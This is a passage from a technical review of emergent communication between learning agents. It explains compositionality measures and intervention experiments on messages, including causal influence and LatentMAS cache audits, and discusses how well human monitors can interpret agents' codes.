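The rules and word pieces that such software extracts are most useful if they combine predictably. A code is compositional if the meaning of a message follows from the meanings of its parts and their arrangement. Someone who knows the parts for "fetch", "deliver", "red" and "blue" can then understand "deliver blue" without having seen it before. Mordatch and Abbeel's "GOTO, GREEN" seemed compositional, with one symbol for the action and one for the landmark.

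Researchers usually hope that agents with a compositional code will better handle combinations not seen in training, and that new agents will learn the code faster. Kharitonov and Baroni (2020) challenge both expectations in *Emergent Language Generalization and Acquisition Speed are not tied to Compositionality*. They also consider the standard definition of compositionality too loose to be useful, since it admits even very opaque codes. Their stricter version, naïve compositionality, requires each symbol to refer to exactly one element of the input, regardless of the symbols around it.

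Compositional structure has a more practical benefit for a person monitoring subgoals, who can interpret the messages with a shorter dictionary. With 10 actions and 10 objects, a compositional dictionary needs 20 entries, while an unstructured one needs 100, though the shorter dictionary may still give the wrong meanings.

### Four measures of structure

Topographic similarity is high when similar meanings have similar messages. For every pair of inputs, the researcher calculates a distance between the meanings, such as the number of attributes that differ, and a distance between the messages, usually the fewest symbol edits that turn one into the other. The score is the rank correlation between the two lists of distances. It is 1 if both lists rank the pairs in the same order and negative if similar meanings tend to have dissimilar messages.

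Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues (2020), in *Compositionality and Generalization in Emergent Languages*, added two measures of more specific kinds of structure. Positional disentanglement is high when each position in the message is informative about only one attribute:

posdis = (1/L) Σ [I(s_j; a₁) − I(s_j; a₂)] / H(s_j),

where L is the message length, s_j is the symbol in position j and H(s_j) is its entropy. The attributes a₁ and a₂ are the two with which that symbol shares the most mutual information. Bag-of-symbols disentanglement uses the same formula but replaces s_j with the number of times a given symbol appears anywhere in the message, and averages over the vocabulary. It suits codes in which order doesn't matter, as in "cats and dogs" and "dogs and cats".

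Tree reconstruction error, from Andreas (2019), in *Measuring Compositionality in Representation Learning*, requires more preparation. The researcher has to know how each input is built from parts, such as ⟨fetch, red⟩, and choose a rule * for combining message pieces and a distance δ between messages. An algorithm then looks for the pieces that best reproduce the real messages:

TRE = (1/n) Σ δ(f(x_i), f̂(d_i)), with f̂(⟨d, d′⟩) = f̂(d) * f̂(d′).

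Here f(x_i) is the sender's message for input i, and f̂(d_i) is the message assembled from pieces according to that input's structure d_i. An error of 0 means the pieces reproduce every message exactly.

These measures can give very different results for the same language. Chaabouni and colleagues made up two small languages that both have a topographic similarity of 0.75. One scores 0.79 for positional disentanglement and 0.13 for bag-of-symbols disentanglement, while the other scores 0.43 and 1. Across the languages their trained agents developed, the correlation between topographic similarity and positional disentanglement was only 0.08. Readers therefore learn little from a description of a code as "compositional" unless they know which measure was used.

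### Two codes for the same four sub-tasks

Suppose a manager can ask a worker to fetch or deliver a red or blue block, with all four sub-tasks equally common. Each message has two symbols:

| Sub-task | Straight code | Crossed code |
|---|---|---|
| Fetch red | aa | aa |
| Fetch blue | ab | bb |
| Deliver red | ba | ba |
| Deliver blue | bb | ab |

Both codes identify every sub-task unambiguously. In the straight code, the first symbol gives the action and the second gives the colour. In the crossed code, the second symbol still gives the colour, but the first is "a" for both "fetch red" and "deliver blue", so the reader needs both symbols to know the action.

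Topographic similarity compares the six pairs of sub-tasks:

| Pair | Attributes that differ | Symbols that differ, straight | Symbols that differ, crossed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fetch red, fetch blue | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Fetch red, deliver red | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Fetch red, deliver blue | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Fetch blue, deliver red | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Fetch blue, deliver blue | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Deliver red, deliver blue | 1 | 1 | 2 |

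The straight code scores 1 because its distances match the attributes exactly, while the crossed code scores −0.5. The straight code's positional disentanglement is also 1, and the crossed code's is 0.5 because one of its two positions is informative about a single attribute and the other about neither.

Bag-of-symbols disentanglement reverses the ranking of the two codes, with 0 for the straight code and ⅓ for the crossed one. A reader who only counted symbols would confuse ab and ba in the straight code. In the crossed code, both messages are deliveries, so a reader can still identify the action from the counts.

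Suppose tree reconstruction error uses the rule "write the action's symbol, then the colour's" and measures distance as the number of wrong symbols. The straight code then has an error of 0 and the crossed code an error of 0.5 symbols per message. But under the rule "write a if the two pieces match and b if they don't, then write the colour's symbol", the crossed code has an error of 0 and the straight code 0.5. Andreas warns that in the extreme case, where every input has its own structure and the evaluator may choose any rule, some rule always brings the error down to 0.

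High scores can also be due to luck in such a small example. There are 24 ways to assign four messages to four sub-tasks, and eight of them have a topographic similarity of 1, so a manager that assigned messages at random would get a perfect score a third of the time. With four actions, four colours and four symbols, the chance of a perfect score falls to about one in 18 billion.

### A worker that ignores the colour symbol

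Suppose the manager uses the straight code, but the worker ignores the second symbol and always handles the red block. Half of the manager's instructions are then for a sub-task the worker doesn't perform. The topographic similarity is still 1, because all four measures depend only on the inputs and the messages.

A researcher could try to fix this by comparing the messages with the sub-tasks the worker performed. That helps less than one might expect:

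| | Straight code, worker ignores colour | Crossed code, worker obeys |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions carried out | 50% | 100% |
| Topographic similarity with the manager's subgoals | 1 | −0.5 |
| Topographic similarity with the sub-tasks performed | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Positional disentanglement with the sub-tasks performed | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The unfaithful messages have higher topographic similarity than the faithful ones, and positional disentanglement is the same for both. Compositional structure is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for faithfulness. Someone with a four-entry dictionary can get accurate information from the crossed code, even though its parts don't match the parts of the task.

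The measures can't detect reversed meanings either. As with reward in the signalling games, swapping "fetch" and "deliver" throughout would leave every score unchanged.

### Restrictions that produced a compositional code

Agents often succeed without developing this kind of structure. Kottur, Moura and colleagues (2017), in *Natural Language Does Not Emerge 'Naturally' in Multi-Agent Dialog*, trained pairs of agents on a question-and-answer game with 64 objects, each with one of four colours, four shapes and four styles. The answerer saw the object, while the questioner couldn't see it but knew which two attributes it had to report, such as colour and shape. In each of two rounds, the questioner sent one symbol and the answerer replied with one. Both agents received a reward of 1 if the questioner got both attributes right and −10 otherwise.

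In all three versions of the game, the agents reached 100% on the objects used in training. They differed on new ones:

| Questioner's symbols | Answerer's symbols | Answerer remembers the first round | Both attributes right | At least one right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 64 | Yes | 25.6% | 79.5% |
| 3 | 12 | Yes | 38.5% | 88.4% |
| 3 | 4 | No | 74.4% | 94.9% |

When each agent had 64 symbols, the answerer mostly ignored the questions and used the two symbols it sent to identify the object. The second version had one symbol for each attribute and one for each value. The agents still did not develop a compositional code, although this vocabulary seems ideal for one. The questioner conveyed the whole task in its first symbol, and the answerer used its two symbols jointly to indicate one of 16 pairs of values, so its second symbol had no meaning of its own.

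Symbols acquired stable meanings only in the third version, where the questioner used X to ask for the colour, Y for the shape and Z for the style. Even then, the meaning of an answer depended on the question, since 1 meant "blue" after X and "triangle" after Y. A monitor that recorded only the answerer's messages couldn't interpret them.

Kottur and colleagues reduced the answerer's vocabulary and removed its memory in the same step, so their comparison doesn't show which change mattered more. The test was also small, with 12 held-out objects according to *Emergence of Compositional Language with Deep Generational Transmission* (2019), which also describes shortcomings in the evaluation.

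The small number of objects may explain some of the failures. In 2020, Chaabouni and colleagues trained agents on inputs with two attributes and found that they got none of the new combinations right when each attribute had 10 values, but nearly all of them right when each had 100. Larger vocabularies did no harm, contrary to what Kottur and colleagues had suggested, and the agents in the larger settings could not learn without spare channel capacity. On average, the smallest channel that worked had 5.9 times as many possible messages as there were inputs.

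### New combinations without compositional messages

In Chaabouni and colleagues' game, the sender saw two to four attributes, each with 4 to 100 possible values, and the receiver had to reproduce them from the message. The agents trained on 90% of the combinations and were tested on the remaining 10%. Accuracy on the test combinations rose with the number of possible inputs (rank correlation 0.86).

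When the researchers fixed the sample at 10,000 combinations and increased the number of values per attribute from 100 to 140 to 200, accuracy fell from 92.7% to 66.7% to 22.8%. The agents needed to see each value alongside many others, so larger sets helped by more than just providing extra training examples.

How compositional a code was had little to do with how well it generalized to new combinations. Accuracy on new combinations was significantly correlated with at least one of the three compositionality measures in only 4 of 141 settings. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because most settings had at most 10 successful runs, and with 10 runs a rank correlation has to be around 0.8 to reach the significance threshold used. The range of scores within a single setting is more convincing. Among codes with over 98% accuracy on new combinations, positional disentanglement ranged from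 0.02 to 0.72 and topographic similarity from 0.11 to 0.64.

For positional disentanglement, the reverse relationship was stronger. Of codes with positional disentanglement above 0.5, 90% achieved more than 80% accuracy on new combinations, compared with 11% of codes with topographic similarity above 0.5. These percentages combine settings with few and many inputs, so they may partly reflect which settings tend to produce high scores.

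Kharitonov and Baroni tested the relationship more directly in 2020 by writing the senders' codes themselves. The input had two attributes, i₁ and i₂, with 31 values each. In the compositional code, each symbol gave one attribute. In the entangled code, the symbols gave their difference and sum:

m₁ = (i₁ − i₂) mod 31, m₂ = (i₁ + i₂) mod 31.

They then trained receivers on three tasks, with 20 runs of each combination. For one type of receiver, accuracy on new inputs was:

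| What the receiver had to produce | Compositional code | Entangled code |
|---|---|---|
| The two attributes | 97% | 8% |
| Their difference and sum | 6% | 97% |
| Another linear transformation of them | 0% | 0% |

Learning speed followed the same pattern. Receivers of the compositional code needed about 5 passes through the data to learn the attributes and 20 to learn the difference and sum, and these numbers were reversed for the entangled code. Receivers benefited from a match between the symbols and the values they had to produce.

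The crossed code has the same property. If "fetch red" and "deliver blue" both take the worker to the left-hand room, and the other two sub-tasks take it to the right, then the first symbol names the room and the second names the colour. The crossed code therefore has a topographic similarity of 1 when the researcher describes the sub-tasks by room and colour. It would also be the better code for a worker that needs to know which way to go. A low score may therefore mean only that the researcher divided the sub-tasks differently from the agents.

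Kharitonov and Baroni suggest that researchers might drop compositionality as a goal and aim directly for the properties they want, such as fast learning. *Measuring non-trivial compositionality in emergent communication* (2020) accepts that the relationship between compositionality and success in novel situations is nuanced, but still regards such success as an intuitive hallmark of compositionality.

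### Messages about what happened first

Unlike the agents in these games, those in the two "Foraging Games" of *From Grunts to Grammar* (Piriyajitakonkij, Pan and colleagues, 2025) have to move and carry out a sequence of sub-tasks. Two agents move around a five-by-five grid, each seeing only the three-by-three area around it, and can send one of four symbols per step. They have to pick up items together. In the score game, each agent sees the score of one of two items, and they must pick up the higher-scoring one. In the order game, two items appear at different times during the first six steps, and the agents must collect them in order of appearance. In this game, they can exchange messages only when they are next to each other.

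Three agents trained in pairs succeeded in 97.5% of order games. Simple classifiers, trained on 3,500 strings of messages and tested on 1,500, recovered both when and where an item appeared more often than chance. The messages therefore carried information about past observations, such as "the left item appeared second", which an agent would need to collect the items in the right order. This analysis did not test whether the messages also identified the item an agent was going for at that moment.

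The researchers base their case for compositionality on the score game, where they compared messages with the items' scores and positions. Topographic similarity rose as the population grew and levelled off at around 6 agents, or 12 to 15 if agents also practised with copies of themselves. The highest similarity came from just two agents that practised with copies, but the researchers caution that such a code may be overfitted to one partner.

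The length of the message strings could also inflate these scores. Each string contains every symbol that an agent sent in an episode, and agents probably take longer to reach items that are farther away. Two strings could then differ because the items were in different places, even if the agent had sent the same symbol at every step. Repeating the calculation with every symbol replaced by the same one, without changing the strings' lengths, would show how much length affects the scores.

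There is better evidence that the messages in the score game were useful. When both items had high scores, so that neither agent could easily guess which was better, agents with a communication channel succeeded 85% of the time. Agents trained without messages succeeded 40% of the time if they couldn't see each other and 60% if they could. Evidently, agents can also get some of the information in messages by watching a partner move.

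In the score game, two agents trained only with each other succeeded 98.7% of the time together, but an agent playing with a copy of itself succeeded only 6.5% of the time. Each could understand its partner's code but not its own, so a dictionary based on one agent's messages could give badly wrong meanings for the other's. Training three agents together raised success with copies to 94.4%, and letting two agents practise with copies of themselves raised it to 96.8%.

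### Nested messages

Sub-tasks can be nested as well as ordered. A worker might open a door, open a box inside the room, close the box and then close the door. To understand a message about this plan, the receiver must match each "close" to its "open". Parsing means working out how the symbols group together.

Kato, Ueda and Miyao (2025), in *Why Are Parsing Actions for Understanding Message Hierarchies Not Random?*, compared receivers that had a stack, a memory in which the most recently added item is removed first. One type learned how strongly to add, remove and read items at each step. Another used the same strengths every time, which amounts to reading from left to right. A third used random strengths, redrawn even when a message was repeated. Earlier work had found, surprisingly, that receivers with random parsing did well on messages about lists of attributes.

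The researchers replaced those lists with nested brackets of one, four or nine types and trained 24 pairs of agents in each setting. A receiver only has to count the open brackets when there is one type, but it must remember the order in which they opened when there are several. With several types, random parsing tended to do worse than the other methods on new meanings. However, the maximum length also fell from 18 brackets with one type to 8 with four and 6 with nine, so the comparison doesn't completely isolate the effect of nesting.

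In a second experiment, Kato and colleagues returned to lists of attributes and added a training term that favours predictable messages. Random parsing still tended to be more accurate than the other methods on new meanings. But during training, receivers that used random parsing assigned lower and lower probabilities to the messages about new meanings, while receivers that used the other methods assigned higher ones. Kato and colleagues interpret this as a high cognitive load that people would avoid, which makes random parsing implausible as a model of human understanding.

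The success of random parsing on simple lists is the more troubling result for a monitor, because it shows that a receiver can recover every attribute without grouping the symbols as a human reader would. The usual measures, positional and bag-of-symbols disentanglement, wouldn't reveal a problem with nesting either, because they treat the input as a list of attributes. Tree reconstruction error can represent nested parts, but only if the researcher supplies the right tree.

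### Whether structure makes messages easier to check

The best argument for compositional codes is that new receivers learn them more easily. Chaabouni and colleagues froze senders whose codes worked well on new combinations, then trained new receivers with them. The correlation between positional disentanglement and learning speed was 0.87 for receivers with the original design, 0.71 for a smaller network and 0.35 for a different architecture. Averaged across all the message lengths and vocabularies they tested, the correlations were 0.75, 0.62 and 0.61. The correlation largely disappeared for the longest messages, which had 50 symbols.

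A person compiling a dictionary of the messages is in much the same position as a new receiver. The new receivers learned to recover what the sender had seen, with the correct answers provided during training. Their scores did not depend on how the original receiver acted, so a code could be easy for them to learn even if the original receiver partly ignored it.

Structure also makes it easier to find out which part of a message the receiver uses. Chaabouni and colleagues compared two codes that both had over 99% accuracy on new combinations, one with positional disentanglement of 0.70 and one with 0.05. They shuffled the symbols in one position across all the messages and measured how often the original receiver still got each attribute right:

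| Position shuffled | Code scoring 0.70: first attribute | Code scoring 0.70: second attribute | Code scoring 0.05: first attribute | Code scoring 0.05: second attribute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 89% | 69% | 31% | 18% |
| Second | 100% | 3% | 30% | 25% |
| Third | 1% | 100% | 15% | 20% |

In the more structured code, the third position clearly conveys the first attribute, the second position conveys the second attribute, and the first position resolves the remaining ambiguities. In the less structured code, shuffling any position disrupts both attributes, so a person would struggle to say what any one symbol contributes. The receiver decoded both codes almost perfectly.

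Assuming structure that isn't there can be worse than having no dictionary. A monitor that has seen aa used for "fetch red" and ba for "deliver red" would naturally conclude that the first symbol names the action, and so read bb as "deliver blue" and ab as "fetch blue". If the manager uses the crossed code, bb means "fetch blue" and ab means "deliver blue". An alarm for deliveries would then go off when the worker fetched the blue block but not when the worker delivered it. Lipinski and colleagues' dictionary of separate parts for number and position had a similar weakness.

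Even when messages really are compositional, this shortens the dictionary needed to read them more than it reduces the work of checking that the worker follows them. With 10 actions and 10 objects, 20 entries are enough to read a compositional code. But the worker might act on the colour symbol when fetching and not when delivering, so a monitor that has tested each symbol in only one combination could miss the failure.

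## Experiments that alter the message

The observer's log can't show whether the worker fetched the key because of message A or because both agents were reacting to the same thing, such as the worker not having a key yet. An experiment can. The researcher pauses an episode just before the worker receives A, gives it B instead and leaves everything else unchanged. If the worker now opens the door, the message made the difference. (If the worker's choices are partly random, the researcher has to run both versions many times or compare the probabilities directly.)

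Suppose the worker ignores its messages and fetches a key whenever it doesn't have one, which happens in half the episodes. The manager sends A in exactly those episodes. In the log, p(fetch | A) = 1 and p(fetch | B) = 0, as if the worker obeyed every message. If the researcher sets the message at random, the worker fetches the key half the time after either message. In the notation of causal inference, p(fetch | do(A)) = p(fetch | do(B)) = ½, where "do" means that someone set the message regardless of what the manager would have sent.

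### Causal influence of communication

In 2019, Lowe and colleagues turned this idea into a score called causal influence of communication. Computing it requires access to both agents' policies:

1. Choose a situation and fix what each agent observes.
2. From the manager's policy, take the probability p(m) of each message in that situation.
3. Give the worker each message in turn, and take the probability p(a | m) of each action from its policy.
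4. Average over the messages to get p(a) = Σ p(m) p(a | m).
5. Calculate Σ p(m) p(a | m) log [p(a | m) / p(a)], summing over messages and actions.
6. Repeat for many situations and average the results.

Step 5 also computes mutual information, but within a single situation. Instantaneous coordination pools the situations first, so it gave 0 bits for the worker that perfectly obeyed "the nearer one" and "the farther one".

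Suppose the worker in the key room already holds a key that fits the door, and a spare key lies on the floor, so it can do either job. It fetches the spare 90% of the time after A and 20% of the time after B, and opens the door otherwise. The manager sends each message half the time, so p(fetch) = 0.55. The calculation for each message is:

A: 0.9 log₂(0.9/0.55) + 0.1 log₂(0.1/0.45) = 0.42 bits

B: 0.2 log₂(0.2/0.55) + 0.8 log₂(0.8/0.45) = 0.37 bits

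The causal influence in this situation is their average, 0.40 bits. The figure for a single message is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the listener's action distribution after receiving that message and its average action distribution. *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* used this divergence to reward senders in 2018.

The score has an awkward feature, because step 2 weights each message by how often the manager would send it:

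| How often the manager sends A in this situation | Causal influence |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.40 bits |
| 90% | 0.16 bits |
| 100% | 0 bits |

The worker is equally obedient in all three rows. A manager that has learned exactly which message suits each situation therefore scores 0, however well the worker obeys. Weighting all messages equally solves this, but the worker then has to respond to messages it would rarely receive in that situation.

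Published scores also need care, because a score can be well above 0 even when messages have almost no effect. In 2019, Lowe and colleagues listed minimum scores of 1.386, 1.792 and 2.303 for their matrix games, in which changing the message hardly ever changed the other player's move. These minimums are the natural logarithms of 4, 6 and 10, the numbers of messages available, whereas mutual information is 0 when the message has no effect. Only the amount above the minimum is informative, and in the smallest games it averaged 0.022.

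*Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation* points out that the researcher must hold the listener's memory fixed as well as its view, since earlier events could otherwise affect both the message and the action. Memory also makes a negative result harder to interpret. A worker that received instruction A ten steps ago may still be carrying it out when instruction B arrives, so replacing only the latest message would seem to have no effect. To test an instruction, the researcher should replace it from the moment the manager first sends it.

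Both papers measure the message's effect on only the listener's next action, which is too short a period to judge a message about a sub-task. If the spare key and the door are both to the left, the worker's first step is the same after A and B, and the score is 0 even if the message determines every later step. Lowe and colleagues suggest sampling a few messages and following behaviour over a longer period. For subgoals, it makes sense to let the worker run until it completes a sub-task. The manager might respond to the unexpected behaviour by sending a correction before then, so the researcher also has to decide whether to keep the replacement message in place.

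### Blank, random, swapped and chosen messages

Researchers can replace a message in several ways, and the choice can completely change the result:

| Replacement | What it tests | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Blank: zeros or no message | Whether the worker needs a message at all | The worker may never have encountered a blank in training |
| Random: any symbol, or random numbers | Whether the worker reacts to the channel | Random numbers may resemble no real message |
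| Swapped: a real message from another episode | Whether the message has to belong to this episode | A wrong message can actively mislead the worker |
| Chosen: a message the researcher picks for its expected effect | Whether a particular message does what the researcher predicts | The message may be familiar but unusual in that situation |

A neural network learns to respond sensibly to inputs like those in its training data, but an unfamiliar message can change its behavior for reasons unrelated to the message's content. Suppose a worker fetches the key whenever v + m > 1.5, where v is 1 if it sees a key and 0 if it doesn't, and m is the manager's message. The manager sends m = 1 in every episode, so its messages carry no information, and the worker fetches every key it sees. If a researcher sets m to 0, the sum never exceeds 1 and the worker stops fetching keys. The researcher could wrongly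 conclude that the manager had been telling the worker what to do.

For this reason, Lowe and colleagues warn against switching off a channel after training. They recommend comparing the team with another that trained without a channel from the start. That comparison is fair, but it shows whether having a channel helps agents learn, not what a particular worker does with a particular message.

Cheng, Das and Ramnath (2026), in *When Does Latent Communication Pay?*, show how large the disturbance can be. They studied LatentMAS, a system in which one copy of a language model works on a question and passes its key–value cache to another copy, which gives the answer. The cache contains the numbers that a model stores about text it has already processed. The researchers gave the receiver the right cache, a cache from another question, a cache of zeros, or random numbers with the same mean and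 spread as the real ones. They did this for medical exam questions (MedQA) and school mathematics (GSM8K), which the receiver could read for itself. They also devised a task with a secret list, which paired four made-up names with four made-up words. Only the sender saw the list, and the receiver had to say which name went with a given word. The results for the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B were:

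| Cache the receiver got | Secret list | Medical questions | School mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the same question | 100% | 75.2% | 93.7% |
| From another question | 11.1% | 74.8% | 93.7% |
| Zeros | 1.8% | 60.5% | 93.0% |
| Random numbers | Not tested | 0% | 0.1% |

On the mathematics questions, the receiver did equally well with the right cache and with one from another question, but random numbers ruined its performance. A researcher who tried only random numbers would have concluded that the message was essential. On the medical questions, zeros would have been misleading as well, since they lowered the score by 14.7 points while the wrong cache lowered it by only 0.4 (90% interval −1.3 to 2.1).

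The first column shows that the receiver can use the content when it needs to. With the wrong list, it scored 11.1%, below the 25% expected from guessing, because it often gave the answer that was correct for that list. It did so about 64% of the time, compared with 21% to 23% when it got an irrelevant list. Swapping the message therefore misleads the receiver as well as removing the information it needs. The 1.8% score with zeros probably has a different cause. In a version of the task with the list written as prose, only about a quarter of the receiver's outputs after zeros contained a recognisable answer, and most of the rest ran to the length limit.

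Whether the receiver needs the message matters as much as the type of replacement. When Cheng and colleagues also put the correct list in the receiver's own prompt, it answered every question correctly, even with a cache from another list. A worker that can see whether it is holding the key is in the same situation. If swapping a message changes nothing, the worker may be unable to read it, or may already have the information it needs.

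These problems are less severe for short codes than for latent messages. A worker whose manager uses only A and B has encountered both symbols, whereas almost any random set of numbers is unlike the real messages. Designers can also make blank messages familiar by including them in the agents' alphabet. *Learning to Communicate with Strangers via Channel Randomisation Methods* (Cope and Schoots, 2021) includes a special silence message and defines positive listening by comparison with it. One of the paper's training methods randomly replaces some symbols to help agents communicate with unfamiliar partners. This should also make later random replacements more familiar to the agents.

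Cope and Schoots also count how many alternative messages would change the receiver's behaviour, and they call this count its sensitivity. If a worker fetches the key after message A or C and opens the door after B, its sensitivity when it receives A is 1, because only B would change what it does. Replacing A with C would leave its behaviour the same, so one replacement that has no effect isn't enough to show that a worker ignores its messages.

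### Steering a learner with its own code

The most direct use of a chosen message is to give an agent orders in its own language. *Mastering emergent language* (Mul, Bouchacourt and Bruni, 2019) did this in BabyAI, a set of simple gridworlds in which an agent follows English instructions such as "put the green box next to the green ball". A guide observed the same scene as a learner and sent the learner a message at every step. Each message contained two symbols from an alphabet of three, so there were nine possible messages.

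The guide first learned to copy the actions of an expert trained by reward. It had to pass information through a narrow channel of symbols before choosing its own actions, and it learned how to use those symbols during training. A new learner then trained to copy the same expert, with the guide's messages as an extra input, and learned much faster than a learner without them.

In five of the six BabyAI levels, causal influence tended to fall during training. Mul and colleagues took this to mean that learners came to depend less on the guide. But the guide was also still training, and the score would also have fallen if the guide had become more certain about which message to send. Their plots offer some support for the first explanation, since the learner's actions became less closely tied to the messages during training.

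To test whether they understood the code, the researchers went back to the point in training where causal influence was highest and worked out which action usually followed each message. They then took over the channel and sent messages to make the learner follow two preset routes, a turn on the spot called the "pirouette" and a larger loop around the grid called the "waltz". The learner completed both routes in the simplest level, where the target is the only object, and in another level with distracting objects.

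The two successful routes could have been luck, so the researchers also sent 500 messages chosen at random from those strongly associated with one action. In 2019, the learner took the expected action 76% of the time in the simplest level and 72% of the time in the other. Some mismatches are to be expected because the random messages often contradicted what the learner could see, which the guide's messages seldom did. These rates would be more informative alongside how often the learner took each action regardless of the message. If it moved forward in 60% of steps whatever it received, moving forward after 76% of "forward" messages would suggest only a modest effect. The completed routes are harder to explain by a general preference for certain actions, because they required a particular sequence of moves.

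The experiment shows that people can control an agent with a code it learned in training. But each message referred to a single move, such as turning left, and the learner never trained directly on reward. By contrast, a manager's message about a key has to guide dozens of moves, and the right moves differ from room to room.

### Splitting an effect into parts

An increase in accuracy after adding a channel can come from the message's content or from something else, such as extra computation. In July 2026, Zhang and Emu (2026), in *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?*, published an audit designed to separate the two. Like Cheng and colleagues, they examined LatentMAS, so the agents were language models passing numerical caches. They compared four message settings:

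- **No message.**
- **Other-example message:** the sender's message about a different question from the same test, of roughly the same length.
- **Self-generated message:** a message that the receiver produces about the current question, with the same amount of computation as the sender would use.
- **Current-example message:** the sender's real message about the current question.

They used these settings to define five measures:

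| Measure | What it compares | What it asks |
|---|---|---|
| Positive signalling | The message and whether the sender's own answer is right | Does the message contain information about the sender? |
| Positive listening | Current-example message and no message | Does having a message change the receiver's predictions? |
| Causal influence of communication | Current-example and other-example messages | Does it matter to the predictions which message arrives? |
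| Content-attributable gain | Current-example and other-example messages | Does content about this question improve accuracy? |
| Self-substitution gap | Current-example and self-generated messages | Does a separate sender improve accuracy? |

Zhang and Emu measure positive signalling as mutual information, estimated from the messages. For positive listening and causal influence, they use the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions that is 0 when they are identical. Their causal influence measure has the same name as Lowe and colleagues' score but a different formula. The last two measures are differences in the share of correct answers.

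If U is accuracy, the overall effect of the channel splits exactly:

U(current) − U(none) = [U(other) − U(none)] + [U(current) − U(other)].

The first bracket is the part that remains when the message is about the wrong question, and the second is the content-attributable gain. The results, in percentage points, were:

| Test and model | Questions | Runs | Overall effect | Other-example part | Content part |
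|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Qwen3-4B | 100 | 3 | −1.00 | −6.17 | +5.17 |
| GSM8K, Qwen3-8B | 60 | 2 | +1.67 | +3.96 | −2.29 |
| MATH-500, Qwen3-4B | 60 | 1 | +15.00 | +8.33 | +6.67 |
| MATH-500, Qwen3-8B | 40 | 1 | +10.00 | +8.13 | +1.88 |
| ARC-Challenge, Qwen3-4B | 80 | 2 | −0.63 | −2.97 | +2.34 |
| ARC-Challenge, Qwen3-8B | 40 | 2 | 0.00 | −1.56 | +1.56 |

MATH-500 contains competition mathematics, and ARC-Challenge contains multiple-choice science questions. For each question, the researchers averaged the results of four different other-example messages.

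In the first row, Qwen3-4B's accuracy on GSM8K barely changed because the two parts of the channel's effect had opposite signs and nearly cancelled out. The 95% intervals for both parts exclude zero. On MATH-500, the same model gained 15 points, but more than half of that gain remained when it received messages about other questions. The interval for the content part is 0.42 to 12.50 points, so the content probably helped, though by an uncertain amount. For Qwen3-8B on MATH-500, the interval for the content part includes zero.

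These samples are small. On MATH-500, the 15-point gain amounts to nine more correct answers out of 60, and the 1.88-point content effect is less than one question out of 40. Cheng and colleagues tested Qwen3-4B on GSM8K with 500 questions and five runs, and found a content effect of only 1.52 points (95% interval 0.32 to 2.72). The two studies used different questions and may have differed in other settings. Both estimates have the same sign, but the larger study suggests that 5.17 points is too high for this system in general.

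An other-example message still has content, but the wrong content. The −6.17 points might come from the receiver following reasoning about another problem, or from interference that any message would cause. If wrong content does harm, the content-attributable gain includes both the benefit of the right message and the avoidance of that harm. The equation is exact, but it can't separate these causes.

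A receiver can write its own message about the current question, so Zhang and Emu tested whether a message from a separate sender works better. On GSM8K, Qwen3-4B did 2.00 points worse with the sender's message than with its own, although the interval includes zero. On MATH-500, Qwen3-8B did 10.00 points better with the sender's message, with an interval of 2.50 to 20.00. The channel's overall effect there was also 10.00 points, so the receiver's own message had no effect on average. For Qwen3-4B on MATH-500, the gap was 6.67 points, but the interval includes zero. Zhang and Emu would have counted an effect as negligible if its whole interval lay within one point of zero. On these two tests, none of the intervals for the effects of message content or a separate sender did.

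Changes in prediction did not reliably indicate changes in accuracy. Some runs with large changes in the first word of the answer showed no overall benefit, while runs on MATH-500 showed benefits even where the first word hardly changed. Similarly, a worker could take a different first step after B but still fetch the key.

### Replacing a fact inside a message

In 2026, Gazzaev and colleagues applied similar comparisons to diffusion language models, which start with masked text and fill it in over several passes. Accuracy on their science questions was 8.2 points higher with messages than without (95% interval 5.7 to 10.7), and 34.0 points higher with the right message than with one from another question (interval 30.7 to 37.2). The second difference is larger because accuracy was much lower with the wrong message than with no message.

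They also ran two artificial tasks that split the necessary information between two agents. In the lookup task, each agent had part of a chain of facts, and the receiver needed the whole chain to answer. In the request task, one agent knew which code it needed and the other had the table of codes, so they had to exchange a request and a reply. Zhang and Emu's equation gives the following split for all three tasks:

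| Task | Examples | No message | Right message | Message from another example | Overall effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup | 2,000 | 8.6% | 72.9% | 9.3% | 64.3 = 0.7 + 63.6 |
| Request and reply | 1,024 | 9.8% | 100% | 0% | 90.2 = −9.8 + 100 |
| Science questions | 1,000 | 72.6% | 80.8% | 46.8% | 8.2 = −25.8 + 34.0 |

In the lookup task, replacing the message with zeros, random numbers or the receiver's own message left accuracy near chance. This task most clearly separates the effect of a message's content from the effect of receiving any message, because a message from another example did about as well as no message. For the science questions, the content effect of 34 points is accurate but easily mistaken for the gain from communication, which was only 8.2 points.

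The most informative replacement message came from changing one fact that the sender saw while leaving the receiver's own input alone. In the lookup task, the receiver changed its answer in 89.4% of examples and gave the answer matching the new fact in 72.9%. In the request task, it gave the new answer every time. Because these tests required a specific answer, a receiver that was merely confused by a strange message would have failed them.

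Timing also affected the results. In the request task, one exchange just before the answer gave only 10.8% accuracy, because the other agent had no chance to look up the code. On the science questions, one late exchange gave 87.8%, better than four exchanges spread over the process. Replacing a message too late for it to be useful could therefore seem to have no effect, even if the same replacement would have mattered earlier. Gazzaev and colleagues trained these channels with supervision, so the tests don't show what agents would put in a communication code they developed for reward.

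### Checking that a message produces the sub-task it names

A message can change behaviour without naming the behaviour that results. Suppose A sends the worker left and B sends it right, while the observer's dictionary says "fetch the key" and "open the door". A researcher sends each message 25 times in two layouts, with the worker again holding a key that fits the door:

| Message | Fetched the spare key when it was on the left | Fetched the spare key when it was on the right |
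|---|---|---|
| A | 24 of 25 | 1 of 25 |
| B | 1 of 25 | 24 of 25 |

With equal weight on the two messages, causal influence is 0.76 bits in either layout. It would be the same if A always meant "fetch the key" or always meant "open the door", so it doesn't distinguish between these meanings. The influence reward in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation* has the same limitation. The paper argues that a listener trained only on task reward will respond to a message only if it contains useful information. But a message such as "go left" can be useful without naming the job that the listener then does, and the reward doesn't require it to name the job.

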